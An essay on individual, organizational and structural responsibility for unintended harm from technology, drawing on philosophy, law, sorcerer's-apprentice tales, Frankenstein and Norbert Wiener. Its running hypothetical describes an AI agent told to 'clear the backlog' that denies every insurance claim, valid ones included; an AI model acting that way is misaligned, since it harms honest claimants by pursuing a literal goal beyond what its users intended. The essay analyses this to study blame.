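# Individual and structural responsibility for the unintended harms of powerful technology

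## What it means to be responsible for harm nobody intended

Responsibility for unintended harm, a subject in moral philosophy, law and the study of accidents, concerns the blame people deserve and the duties they owe when their actions lead to damage they did not intend. Powerful technology makes this responsibility harder to judge, because one short command can set off a long series of events and because many people build, sell and run the machine. Maximilian Kiener, writing on the University of Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, described how Amazon's voice assistant Alexa told a ten-year-old girl to touch a live plug with a penny, and her mother stepped in. He asked who would have been responsible if the girl had been hurt: Amazon, the parents who were not watching, or the authorities that allowed the product onto the market.

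Suppose an insurance company has thousands of undecided claims and assigns them to an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as a browser, code or accounts. A manager who has to empty the queue by Friday asks a clerk to handle it, and the clerk tells the agent to "clear the backlog." Denying a claim closes it, just as paying it does, and by the next morning the agent has denied every claim, including the valid ones. No one involved wanted honest claimants to go unpaid. The insurer, which put the system into service, is usually called the deployer, and the clerk, who gave it the task, is the user. Another company, the developer, built the agent's underlying model but never tested it on bulk decisions. Rival insurers already use similar systems to settle claims within days and are winning customers with their speed, and the insurance regulator has no rule on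 automated denials.

### Unintended, unforeseen and unforeseeable harm

A consequence is unintended when the actor did not aim at it, even if the actor foresaw it. If the insurer's managers expected a fast agent to turn down some valid claims and accepted that for the sake of speed, those denials would be unintended but foreseen. A consequence is unforeseen when the actor did not expect it, and unforeseeable when no reasonable person in the actor's position could have expected it. Every unforeseeable harm is unforeseen, and every unforeseen harm is unintended, but neither statement holds in reverse. Most of the difficult cases involve harm that somebody did not foresee but could have.

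Philosophers disagree about how exactly a person must foresee a harm to be responsible for it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). Some hold that a person is to blame for a result only if he believed that an event of exactly that kind might follow. Others think it enough that he believed someone might come to harm. The disagreement matters a great deal for AI because, as Kiener put it, we may know in principle that medical AI can misdiagnose patients and that autonomous cars can hit pedestrians, without knowing when or why it will happen. Suppose the developer in the claims case knew that its model sometimes misread instructions, but did not know that the model might reject an insurer's whole queue. The developer foresaw the harm by the general standard but not by the exact one.

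The American sociologist Robert K. Merton's 1936 essay "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action" gives the best-known list of reasons why actions have results nobody expected. The simplest of the five is ignorance. The chemists who introduced chlorofluorocarbons as a safe refrigerator coolant around 1930 did not know that these gases destroy ozone. Another is error, which Merton thought often came from habit, since people assume that what worked before will work again. The engineers of the Ariane 5 rocket reused guidance software from Ariane 4, which flew a different path, and in 1996 the new rocket veered off course and broke up within a minute of launch. A third is what Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest", which means wanting a near result so much that one does not look past it, as when farmers irrigate dry land for a larger harvest and over the years fill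 the soil with salt. Basic values can have the same effect. A programmer who believes that all software should be free to everyone may publish a hacking tool on principle, without considering what strangers will do with it. The last reason is the self-defeating prediction, a forecast that changes the behavior it predicts, as when a navigation app shows a side street as clear and the drivers who follow its advice block the street.

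Merton was explaining how such results come about, which does not by itself excuse the people who cause them. The chemists could hardly have foreseen the damage to the ozone layer in 1930, but a farmer who thinks only of this year's harvest could have thought further ahead. The clerk in the claims case erred out of habit, because her human colleagues had always understood "clear the backlog" to mean deciding each claim on its merits. The manager was thinking of Friday, which is an example of what Merton meant by immediate interest.

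### What "responsible" can mean

People who seem to disagree about an accident sometimes mean different things by "responsible". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this with a story about a drunken sea captain, who was responsible for his passengers because of his post and responsible for the loss of the ship because he caused it. A chapter of *Hart on Responsibility* describes the four senses Hart distinguished, which concern a person's role, causal part, liability and mental capacity. For harm from technology, a slightly different set of categories is more useful: causing harm, culpability, liability, accountability and forward-looking responsibility.

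A person can cause harm without being at fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who causes an explosion by flipping a switch. If that person had no reason to expect an explosion, they still caused it, but it is unclear whether they deserve blame. Culpability means deserving blame for a wrong. The clerk certainly helped to cause the denials, but whether she is culpable depends on what she controlled and knew.

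Liability is a legal duty to pay or to undergo punishment, and it often goes with culpability but can exist without it. Duff's *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009) discusses the English offense of causing polluting matter to enter controlled waters. A person is guilty of this offense even if he did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that he was committing it. Lawyers call this strict liability. Duff considers it unjust to convict people who were not at fault, but he sets out the practical argument for doing so. Proving what a shopkeeper knew about unsafe food is slow and expensive, and if prosecutors always had to prove it, more shopkeepers would expect to escape conviction and fewer would take precautions.

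Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can impose consequences. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) called that someone a forum, which may be a court, a parliament, a superior or a journalist. The party explaining itself may be a person or an organization. The forum must be able to ask questions and pass judgment. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity that ruins a career, but Bovens regarded an explanation given without any possibility of consequences as only a non-committal supply of information. An insurer that posts a report about its failed agent on its website is transparent, but it is accountable only if somebody can question it about the report and impose consequences.

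People can be required to explain a harm without being presumed guilty of it. Duff imagines a man who comes home to find his car damaged and a neighbor who admits driving into it. The owner can demand an explanation at once, but he should not blame the neighbor before hearing it, because the neighbor may have swerved to avoid a small boy. If the neighbor swerved to avoid a snail, the owner can blame the neighbor for the damage. Likewise, an inquiry into a company's product need not treat the company as guilty, even if the company objects that it does.

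Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to repair a harm or prevent its recurrence, and it can fall on people who did nothing wrong. Iris Marion Young's *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005) argued that obligations of justice arise from social processes that extend beyond any one state. In her example, the clothing trade, everyone who contributes to the processes that produce injustice shares a duty to work to remedy it. Philosophers also use "forward-looking" for a theory of blame itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moritz Schlick held that asking who is responsible means asking where punishment or reward will change future conduct. Schlick justified blame by its effects, whereas a duty of repair can exist where nobody deserves blame. A chief executive who joins the insurer a week after the denials is not culpable for them, but still has a duty to see that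 staff reopen the claims.

### Control, knowledge and negligence

Philosophers usually hold that a person is to blame for an action if and only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about it. Duff illustrates both conditions with a visitor who knocks over a Ming vase in a hallway, and so helps to cause the breakage, but is not to blame. In one version, a child runs into him so hard that he stumbles, so he has no control. In the other, someone has just put the vase behind the door he opens, and he doesn't know it is there and couldn't be expected to.

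The knowledge condition has several parts. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill, and Mary, standing on it, falls and breaks an arm. Before blaming John, we would want to know whether he was aware of what he was doing, of its moral significance, of its likely consequences and, on some views, of alternatives to it. The clerk in the claims case knew that she was giving an order and that decisions on claims matter to the people who file them. She did not know that the agent would treat denying a claim as a way to clear a file. Her control was also partial, because she chose every word of the instruction but none of the agent's later steps. Some philosophers think that learning machines open a responsibility gap, in which harm seems to call for blame but no human meets the conditions for it. A separate difficulty, the problem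 of many hands, is finding a responsible person when many people each contributed a little.

Negligence relaxes the knowledge condition. A negligent person did not know of the risk but should have known. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes that the American Law Institute completed in 1962, has four grades of culpability, and the clerk's state of mind could fit any of them:

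- She acts purposely if it is her conscious object that the agent deny valid claims.
- She acts knowingly if she wants only an empty queue but is practically certain that valid claims will go down with the rest.
- She acts recklessly if she is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk of this and disregards it.
- She acts negligently if the risk never occurs to her and she should have been aware of it.

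The Model Penal Code recognizes four grades of culpability: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Only purpose requires that the person aimed at the harm, so "nobody meant this to happen" is not a complete defense. Criminal law limits liability for negligence, however. Under the Code, the failure to notice a risk must be a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would observe, and negligence is not enough for conviction if a statute doesn't specify a grade of culpability. Duff similarly observes that under English law a visitor who breaks a vase through mere carelessness has not committed criminal damage, though the visitor is morally at fault.

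Some philosophers doubt that merely failing to notice a risk can deserve blame. Michael Zimmerman's argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs it, begins from the premise that a person who acts in ignorance is culpable only if he is culpable for the ignorance. Suppose John is ignorant because he threw away his gym's instruction booklet unread. Throwing it away was culpable only if he knew at the time that he was doing wrong. If he did not know, we must look for an earlier fault. Often there is no point at which the person knowingly did wrong, and on this view he then has an excuse. Opponents hold that a person is culpable if he should and could have known better, given the evidence, his opportunity to take it in and his abilities. Hart's view is close to theirs. As Greenberg reads him in *What Does It Say About Me*, Hart bases responsibility for negligence on a person's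 capacities to do what the law requires.

George Sher's example of a forgotten dog supports the idea that capacity is enough. A mother leaves the dog in a hot car for what should be a few minutes, but a long quarrel at her children's school absorbs her attention, and she returns to find the dog unconscious. She bore it no ill will and broke no earlier duty, yet most readers think her at fault. Skeptics reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that people see the bad outcome and wrongly infer that she did not care. Murray and colleagues (2019) found evidence against that reply, because ordinary people's judgments in such cases depended mainly on whether the person had an adequate opportunity to remember. The common definition of culpability also supports Sher's view, since it includes negligent ignorance as well as knowledge. If blame for negligence depends on opportunity,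 a manager who gives a clerk an hour for a job that needs a day reduces the blame the clerk deserves.

### Individual, organizational and structural causes

An individual cause is something one person did or failed to do, such as the clerk's loose wording. An organizational cause is a feature of one organization, such as its deadlines, budget or reporting lines, that made the harm more likely. The insurer's Friday deadline was an organizational cause, and so was the developer's failure to test the model on bulk decisions. If nobody at the insurer had the job of checking the agent's first hundred decisions, that was another. A structural cause is a condition that no single person or organization controls, such as competition from faster rivals or the missing rule. Whether the insurer itself can deserve blame, over and above its staff, depends on whether it is a group agent, meaning an organization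 that forms judgments and acts in ways not reducible to those of its members.

Writers on AI policy adopted the structural level because their older categories left out some dangers. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) responded to a debate that sorted the dangers of AI into intentional misuse and accidental system failure. It pointed out that some dangers, such as the possibly destabilizing effects of AI on nuclear deterrence, do not fit neatly into either category. The claims case shows the same limit on a small scale. Calling it an accident is accurate but directs attention to the agent and its instruction, and away from the competition that made every insurer hurry.

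The term "structural" has its own drawback. In the forum discussion *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), Rohin Shah remarked that to him it sounds as though no specific person or organization was in the wrong. He added that "accident" does not sound that way when a company has released a product, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. Shah is probably right that many readers hear this connotation in "structural", but a harm can have a structural cause and still be partly someone's fault.

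A harm can have several causes at once, and identifying one does not diminish the others. The claimants might have been paid if the clerk had written "decide each claim on its merits", if the manager had allowed a week for a trial run, or if the regulator had been able to require a human signature on every denial. Culpability has to be judged separately for each person, based on what that person controlled and knew. Competition may explain why the manager set the deadline. If the manager also went ahead knowing that nobody had tested the agent, the manager was reckless, even though the competition was real.

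Comparing a company with its rivals can help show how much choice the structure left its managers. Suppose five insurers face the same pressure and four of them test their agents before use. Competition made it tempting for the fifth insurer's managers to rush, but they still had a choice. If all five skip the test because any that waited would lose its customers, each manager has a better excuse, and penalizing one of them will do little to protect future claimants. Harm can also have a structural cause without anyone being culpable, or come from a reckless person in a well-run company under good rules.

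No single kind of evidence settles how to divide responsibility among the levels. Old stories, and the warnings about machines drawn from them, show whom the tellers blamed, and philosophical argument can test whether such blame is fair. Accident inquiries can trace causes, while experiments and surveys can measure whom people actually blame. The AI agent incidents of 2026 provide real cases to compare with the invented one. The law determines who must pay or face punishment.

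## Who is at fault in the old stories

In the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, a beginner uses a magician's spell to make a household object carry water, cannot stop it, and floods the house. Writers have retold the story since the second century, and the magician bears more of the blame in some versions than in others. Five questions make the versions easier to compare: who acts, who gave that person access to the power, who could have stopped the harm, who suffers it, and who answers for it afterwards. The same questions apply to two later stories, W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", in which an employer takes the magician's role, and Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, in which an inventor does.

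### Lucian's magician keeps the spell to himself

The oldest known version of the sorcerer's apprentice story is in Lucian's satirical dialogue *Philopseudes sive incredulus* (*The Lover of Lies*), which A. M. Harmon translated in 1921. An old man named Eucrates tells his guests about traveling through Egypt in his youth with Pancrates, a temple scribe who was said to have spent twenty-three years underground learning magic. Pancrates persuaded him to leave his servants in Memphis, saying they would have plenty of people to wait on them. Wherever they stopped, Pancrates dressed a broom, a pestle or the bar of a door in clothes and said a spell over it. It then walked about like a man, drew water, bought provisions and cooked. When the work was done, Pancrates turned it back with another spell.

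Pancrates shared his other secrets with Eucrates but refused to teach him this one. Eucrates hid in a dark place and overheard the first spell, which was only three syllables long. The next day, while Pancrates was out on business, Eucrates dressed the pestle and told it to carry water. When it had filled the jar, he ordered it to stop, but it kept pouring water into the house. He cut it in two with an axe, and both halves began carrying water. Pancrates came back angry, turned both halves to wood, and then disappeared without warning.

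Eucrates is plainly at fault. He stole the spell, and he had watched Pancrates use a second one to end the magic, so he should have known that he couldn't stop what he was starting. He was reckless if he realized this and went ahead, and at least negligent if he didn't. Pancrates's share of the blame is harder to judge. He could argue that he never gave anyone access to the spell, but he cast it within earshot of a man who badly wanted to learn it, and he was the only person who could stop it. Lucian does not say who owned the flooded house or who cleaned it up.

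The magician Pancrates also leaves without removing the danger. When a guest asks Eucrates whether he can still turn a pestle into a man, he answers that he can, but only halfway, because he never learned to turn it back. If he tried, the house would flood again. Before leaving, Pancrates could have taught him the second spell or made him swear never to use the first, but he did neither.

*Egyptian wisdom* (Harland, 2022) dates Lucian's dialogue to about the 160s and suggests that it may parody stories about traveling abroad to learn secret wisdom. According to the paper, Tychiades, the guest who narrates the dialogue, represents Lucian's own skepticism. Lucian did not write the flood story to teach caution with magic. Tychiades doesn't believe the flood happened, so he doesn't blame Eucrates or Pancrates for it. He blames the old men in the room for filling the heads of Eucrates's young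 sons with superstition.

### Goethe's apprentice forgets the word

Goethe's 1797 ballad *Der Zauberlehrling* puts more of the fault on the apprentice. While the sorcerer is out, the apprentice, who has noted what his master says and does, orders an old broom to fetch water for a bath. When the tub is full, he tells the broom to stop, and only then realizes that he has forgotten the magic word. Unlike Eucrates, from whom Pancrates kept the word, Goethe's apprentice once knew it. His lapse resembles that of the mother who forgot her dog in the hot car, except that he chose to take the risk and was proud of himself for it.

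The apprentice speaks all but the last six lines, and in many of his lines he blames the broom. In Richard Stokes's translation he calls it a "spiteful brute" and a "creature from hell", and he complains that it won't listen, though it is doing what he told it to do. He puts it differently only when his master appears, saying that he cannot get rid of the spirits he summoned. That line has become a common saying in German for people who call up forces they cannot control.

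Goethe's sorcerer says very little, and he speaks only to the brooms. He sends them into the corner and tells them that only their old master can call them forth as spirits. The German adds "zu seinem Zwecke" ("for his purpose"), which Stokes leaves out. Lucian's magician was angry, but Goethe does not show the sorcerer scolding or punishing anybody. The sorcerer does not mention the water on the stairs or explain why he left a pupil alone with magic that the pupil half knew, though the apprentice's delight at his absence suggests that the experiment was predictable.

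### Disney's sorcerer puts everything right

Paul Dukas turned the ballad into an orchestral piece in 1897, and, as the Chicago Symphony Orchestra recounts, Walt Disney's film *Fantasia* made the music famous in 1940. Mickey Mouse plays the apprentice. The sorcerer, tired after a display of magic, goes to bed and leaves his hat behind. Mickey puts it on, brings a broom to life to carry water for him, and falls asleep in a chair, dreaming that he commands the stars and the sea. He wakes up in a flood. When he chops up the broom, every splinter grows into a new broom with its own buckets, and he can't find the remedy in the sorcerer's book.

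The sorcerer then comes down the stairs and parts the water with a gesture, and the flood disappears. He glares at Mickey, takes back the hat, and swats him with the broom. Disney added both the complete repair and the physical punishment. Readers of Lucian and Goethe can still wonder about the wet house, but in the film the sorcerer undoes all the damage in a few seconds, which leaves only the pupil's misbehavior to deal with. The sorcerer's carelessness is also easier to see in the film than in either earlier version, because Mickey uses a hat the sorcerer left lying about instead of a stolen spell, but nobody in the film blames the sorcerer for this.

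Alan Price's review *A Magical Apprenticeship* (2017) sums up the film's moral as a warning to children not to meddle in things their elders understand, because the elders will have to clean up afterwards. Nada Kujundžić writes in *Magic as Power and (Self-)Knowledge* (2017) that the film and the many picture books it inspired were decisive in bringing this kind of apprentice story into children's literature.

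### Apprentices who defeat their masters

Price and Kujundžić were reviewing Jack Zipes's anthology *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (2017), which collects more than fifty such stories from many countries. Zipes, a scholar of German literature and fairy tales, divides them into two types. The "humiliated" apprentice, as in Lucian and Goethe, is a bungler whose failure confirms that he should have obeyed. The "rebellious" apprentice learns magic from a master who exploits him, then uses it to break free. Folklorists had already separated the two in their standard index of tale types, which lists the rebellious story as "The Magician and His Pupil" and the humiliated one as "The Sorcerer's Apprentice".

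The story of the rebellious apprentice has a standard plot, which Zipes sets out in a passage that Maria Tatar quotes in *Jack Zipes's THE SORCERER'S APPRENTICE*. A poor father apprentices his son to a magician. The son learns as much magic as his master and gets away with his parents' help. The magician pursues and imprisons him, but he escapes again by changing his shape. In the Brothers Grimm's 1819 version, which Price retells, the contest ends when the apprentice, as a fox, bites off the head of the magician, who has become a rooster. Tatar describes rebellious apprentices as learning to use their powers responsibly, but that is too favorable a description of this one, whose father had sent him to the magician to learn thieving.

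By Kujundžić's count, the anthology has 13 tales of humiliated apprentices, 35 of rebellious ones, and eight about Krabat, a poor young man from Lusatia, in eastern Germany, who learns enough magic to defeat an evil sorcerer. Zipes treats the Krabat tales as part of the rebellious tradition, so about three-quarters of the stories side with the apprentice. This does not prove that most people who told such stories did too, because Zipes chose which ones to include and has been open about his preference. In a World Literature Today interview, *The Unvarnished Tales of the Brothers Grimm* (2015), he said that neither strand is "totally correct" but called one of them "very authoritarian" and said he would tend to dismiss it.

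The anthology shows that the familiar version is one choice among several, and that it favors the person in charge. Someone who compares an accident to the sorcerer's apprentice has usually picked, without thinking about it, a story in which the junior person is at fault and the senior person fixes the problem. A story in which the master is the danger was just as old and available. But that story, in which the apprentice rebels, involves no accident, because the magician means to keep his pupil captive. It is about who ought to hold power, so readers can use it to raise questions about the master in Goethe's poem, but not to answer them.

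Zipes goes further in *The Master-Slave Dialectic in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice"*, interpreting the rebellious tale through the philosopher Hegel, who argued that a master comes to depend on his slave's labor while the slave discovers his own abilities by working. Price found the introduction to the anthology fascinating but was not fully convinced that the stories rest on German philosophy. One can also defend Goethe's poem against the charge of teaching obedience, because its warning not to start a powerful process without knowing how to stop it is good advice whoever is in charge. A reader can accept that advice without accepting the sorcerer's closing claim that only he may call the spirits, and can conclude that he should have taught his apprentice the stopping word first.

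### The employer in "The Monkey's Paw"

Unlike the apprentice stories so far, W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw" (1902), which the mathematician Norbert Wiener later used as a warning about machines, has an organization in its central scene. A soldier back from India, Sergeant-Major Morris, shows the White family a dried paw that can grant three wishes to each of three men. A holy man put a spell on it to show that people who interfere with fate come to grief. Morris throws the paw on the fire. Mr. White snatches it out, and Morris says not to blame him for what happens. Mr. White wishes for two hundred pounds to pay off the house, at the suggestion of his grown son, Herbert.

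The next day a nervous man from Maw and Meggins, the firm where Herbert works, visits the Whites. He tells them that the machinery caught and killed their son. The firm disclaims all responsibility and admits no liability, he says, but wishes to give them two hundred pounds in view of Herbert's services. He asks them to understand that he is only a servant of the firm and is obeying orders.

The firm accepts neither culpability nor a legal duty to pay, but it pays anyway. The visitor calls the money compensation, but he links it to Herbert's work for the firm, not to any fault in how he died. The visit also gives the parents no accountability, because the one person they could question has no authority to answer, and whoever chose the firm's wording is not there. Jacobs never tells the reader whether the machine had a guard, whether Herbert had been careless, or whether anyone had been hurt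 there before.

Most readers don't notice the omission, because they already blame the paw for Herbert's death. Mr. White's wish came true in a horrible way, and the rest of the story follows the parents as they use the remaining wishes. Jacobs also left room for an ordinary explanation. Mr. White repeats Morris's remark that wishes come true so naturally that one could put it down to coincidence. If it was coincidence, Herbert died in an industrial accident and his father blamed himself for something he had not caused. The magical explanation helps the firm as much as its own careful phrasing does, since a father who thinks he killed his son with a wish is unlikely to ask about the machine.

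### What Frankenstein did wrong

In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), a student, Victor Frankenstein, builds a creature in secret and runs out of the room when it opens its eyes. The creature survives alone, learns to speak by watching a family, and hopes they will accept him, but they drive him off. He rescues a drowning girl, and a man with her shoots him. The creature later kills Frankenstein's little brother and plants evidence on a servant, Justine. Frankenstein is sure the creature did it, but he keeps quiet at her trial because he expects people to think him mad, and the court has her hanged. After Frankenstein breaks a promise to make the creature a companion, the creature kills Frankenstein's closest friend and his bride.

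The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) that *Frankenstein* is about things people create and then fail to care for. He disagreed with those who treat the novel as a warning against forbidden knowledge, a common reading and the moral Frankenstein himself offers to the explorer who takes him aboard his ship. In Winner's reading, Frankenstein brings something new and powerful into the world, gives no thought to how it could live among people, and tries hard to forget it. Winner thought modern societies do much the same when they adopt a technology and neglect its consequences. The French sociologist Bruno Latour argued similarly in his essay *Love Your Monsters* (2011) that Frankenstein's crime was abandoning the creature, not inventing it.

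Latour and Winner drew different lessons from Frankenstein's story. Latour, addressing environmentalists who wanted humanity to retreat from technology, urged people to stay involved with their inventions through every failure, as parents do with children. Winner proposed that people deliberately disconnect some technologies for a time to find out how much they had come to depend on them. Both writers described a duty that continues after creation, which is a form of forward-looking responsibility, and both blamed Frankenstein for neglecting it.

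The novel also gives some support to the older reading. Frankenstein had meant to build a creature of normal size, but the small parts slowed him down, so he made it about eight feet tall. The extra size made the creature more frightening and harder to restrain, and he chose it before he had a creature to abandon. He also worked without telling his teachers or friends, any of whom might have objected. Caring for the creature afterwards might have prevented the murders, but those choices would still have been unwise.

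Shelley also gives the creature a share of the blame. Unlike the apprentice's broom, he can sensibly be blamed, because he reasons, plans and feels remorse. In his defense he says that misery made him a fiend, and he asks why he should be the only criminal when all humankind sinned against him. This comes close to naming a structural cause, since the people who attacked him did not act together and none of them could have made the rest accept him. The dying Frankenstein reviews his conduct and does not find it blameworthy.

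### The stories side by side

| Story | Who acts | Who gave access | Who could have stopped it | Who suffers | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucian | Eucrates | Nobody; he eavesdrops | Pancrates | Whoever owns the house | Nobody; Pancrates leaves |
| Goethe | The apprentice | The sorcerer, by letting him watch | The sorcerer | The household | Nobody |
| *Fantasia* | Mickey | The sorcerer, by leaving his hat | The sorcerer | Nobody for long | Mickey |
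| "The Monkey's Paw" | Mr. White | Morris, reluctantly | Mr. White; perhaps the firm | Herbert and his parents | Nobody; the firm pays but denies responsibility |
| *Frankenstein* | Frankenstein, then the creature | Nobody; he finds the secret himself | Frankenstein | His family and friends, and Justine | Justine, who is innocent |

In all three apprentice stories, only the master can end the flood, and he never has to explain himself. Courts, one kind of forum in Bovens's sense, appear only in *Frankenstein*. The court that tries Justine punishes the wrong person because Victor, who could have corrected it, stays silent.

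Structural causes hardly appear in the old stories. In Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", no rival magician hurries the sorcerer, and no guild is blamed for lacking a rule against leaving pupils alone. This is surely partly because stories need characters, and a scene about a boy with an axe is much easier to write than one about a missing rule. The absence of structural causes from the stories is therefore no evidence that such causes are rare in real accidents.

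In the World Literature Today interview, Zipes said that fairy tales "reflect a society's values and customs and processes". In a later interview, Richard Marshall's *Jack Zipes and the Many Subversions of the Fairytale*, he added that the tales change as people do. The tales are good evidence of which explanations a culture has available when something goes wrong. They cannot show which explanation is true of a real accident, because the author decides the cause in advance. Goethe decided that the apprentice had forgotten the word, and readers cannot check whether the sorcerer taught it properly. Experiments can test whether the version people hear changes how they judge a real case.

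The case of the denied insurance claims would fit several of these plots. In Goethe's version, the clerk left out a few words and her manager came back to put things right. In Lucian's, nobody had shown her how to stop the agent once it was running. In Jacobs's, the insurer sent each claimant a check without admitting liability. Shelley's would focus on the developer, which released a model it had not tested on bulk decisions and then took no further interest in it. An investigator would need the clerk's training records, the manager's emails and the developer's test results to choose among them.

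## How the stories have been used to warn about machines

People who use the old stories as warnings have blamed very different things for the harm. In 1848 Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels blamed an entire economic system. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who applied the sorcerer's apprentice to computers in 1960, pointed to the speed of machines and later to people who use machines to avoid responsibility. AI researchers treated the behavior of the apprentice's broom as a calculation, and several writers in 2026 returned to blaming the pride of whoever gives the command.

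### A whole society as the sorcerer

In the *Communist Manifesto*, Marx and Engels compared modern bourgeois society to a sorcerer who can no longer control the powers he has called up from the underworld. The powers stood for modern industry and trade. As evidence, they cited a series of commercial crises in which industry made more than it could sell and much of the output went to waste.

No single mill owner caused such a crisis or could have prevented one. An owner who cut his output alone would have lost business to other mills. Marx and Engels therefore used the sorcerer to describe a structural cause. They also thought that the usual remedies, such as conquering new markets, prepared the way for worse crises, much as the apprentice ends up with two brooms when he splits one with an axe.

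The German text has *Hexenmeister*, the word Goethe's apprentice uses for his master. In this version the master himself has lost control, so nobody can come home to stop the flood. The comparison is imperfect because a sorcerer is one person who can regret what he did, while a society is made up of people with opposed interests, some of whom profit from the flood. Marx and Engels could explain why crises kept returning, but their image doesn't help us judge a particular owner who kept running a boiler he knew was cracked.

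### Wiener and the speed of machines

Wiener taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In 1949 the New York Times asked him for an essay on the coming machine age. The editor turned down two drafts, according to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*. The essay, *The Machine Age* (1949), stayed in MIT's archives until an independent scholar found it in December 2012.

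Wiener recalled the tales of genies in bottles and "The Monkey's Paw". He thought that people with the power to realize their wishes are "more likely to use it stupidly than to use it intelligently". Machines would do what people asked, whether or not they should have asked for it. In this account, the harm comes from human foolishness. But he also warned that factories almost without employees could bring an industrial revolution of "unmitigated cruelty". This could happen without any command being misunderstood, because the factory owners would be getting what they wanted.

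His better-known argument, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), appeared in *Science* eleven years later and began with programs that play checkers. After ten to twenty hours of practice, such a program could beat the man who had written it, with tactics he had not foreseen. Wiener granted that people might eventually understand any machine they build, but perhaps long after the machine had finished its task. An off switch is then not enough, because the operator also has to know in time that something is going wrong. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because he gets no signals about the position of his body.

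Wiener used the sorcerer's apprentice to make the same point about time. If the boy had needed to look up the stopping spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it. Wiener's industrial example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner may go bankrupt from a huge stock of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once they have started it, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

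That sentence sounds like a demand for perfect instructions if its opening condition is left out. The bottle factory ruins its owner only because the target is output instead of profit and, at the same time, nobody acts on the sales figures for six months. Either a better target or a monthly report would have saved him. In a real firm, different people might be responsible for the two mistakes. Wiener did not need to separate them, because the owner in his example runs the factory and also bears the loss. In the case of the denied insurance claims, the people who lose money never gave the agent any instructions.

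### The scientist inside a slow process

People who retell Wiener's article often leave out its ending. Freethink does, and so does Technology and Society's *Norbert Wiener and the Counter-Tradition to the Dream of Mastery* (2017), an essay by the journalist Doug Hill. In the closing section, "Time Scales", Wiener called the problems he had discussed so far "quasi-moral" and turned to what he considered a "much more directly moral question". He asked what a person should do as part of a process that moves far more slowly than a human life, such as political history or the development of science.

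Wiener wrote that fifty years of science are like a day in the life of an individual. A scientist can see only a small part of the process he contributes to. Even if he believes that science serves good ends, he needs to keep re-examining that belief, which he can do only in part. Wiener did not treat these limits as an excuse. He rejected the naive assumption that it is always better to rush ahead with new powers, and he asked people to use their full imagination to examine where those powers might lead.

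The apprentice's flood comes too fast for him to react, whereas the results of the scientist's work arrive too slowly, and through too many other people, for him to see them. This is close to the problem of many hands. The scientist's lack of knowledge weakens the case for blaming him, but he still has a forward-looking duty to keep checking. The end of the article is therefore more relevant to responsibility than the passage about the broom, and a story about one boy on one afternoon could not illustrate its point.

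According to Hill's essay in Technology and Society, Wiener declined to take part in military and corporate projects, which hurt his career and reduced his income. Yet he wrote in *Cybernetics* (1948) that suppressing the new techniques would only leave them to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers". If he was right, one scientist's refusal might achieve nothing, or even make things worse. Hill adds that a technology can go wrong even in the hands of the most responsible engineers, because it interacts with its surroundings in ways that nobody can fully predict.

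### Who answers for the genie

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a checkers program that learned from experience, replied to Wiener in *Science* in September 1960. He insisted that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, either specified in advance or derived by rules the programmer specified (quoted in *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, Today in Science History).

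Samuel was arguing against the fear that machines would take over, but his argument also seems to make the programmer responsible for everything a machine does. Whether that is fair depends on the difference between specifying something and foreseeing it. The programmer of a checkers program that learns specifies how it will learn. He knows that it will find new moves but can't predict which ones, and if he could, the program would have a hard time beating him.

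Twenty years later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) commented on an earlier paper by Wiener. He wrote that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and that events had shown his fears to be largely unjustified. Samuel preferred the Wiener of 1952, who had traced the danger of machines to "our own stupidities and shortcomings". Wiener never really gave up that view. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, he said the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness".

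Wiener dealt with blame most directly in his last book, *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964). It is best known for comparing automation to magic that grants wishes literally. Someone who asks for £200 without adding that his son must live will get the £200 whether or not the son lives. The book also describes a type of engineer or manager Wiener called the gadget worshiper, who admires machines because they are fast and never talk back. Wiener suspected that such people also wanted to avoid personal responsibility for dangerous decisions by placing it on chance, on their superiors, or on a device with "a presumed objectivity". He compared this to loading some of a firing squad's rifles with blanks, and to the defense of Adolf Eichmann, the Nazi official who said he had followed orders.

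Unlike the apprentice, who is desperate to regain control of the broom, the gadget worshiper may prefer not to be in control, because then he can say that the machine decided. Wiener conceded that this motive is hard to establish in any concrete case. It is still a reason to be careful with the fable, because a person with this motive would like others to believe that the machine would not obey him.

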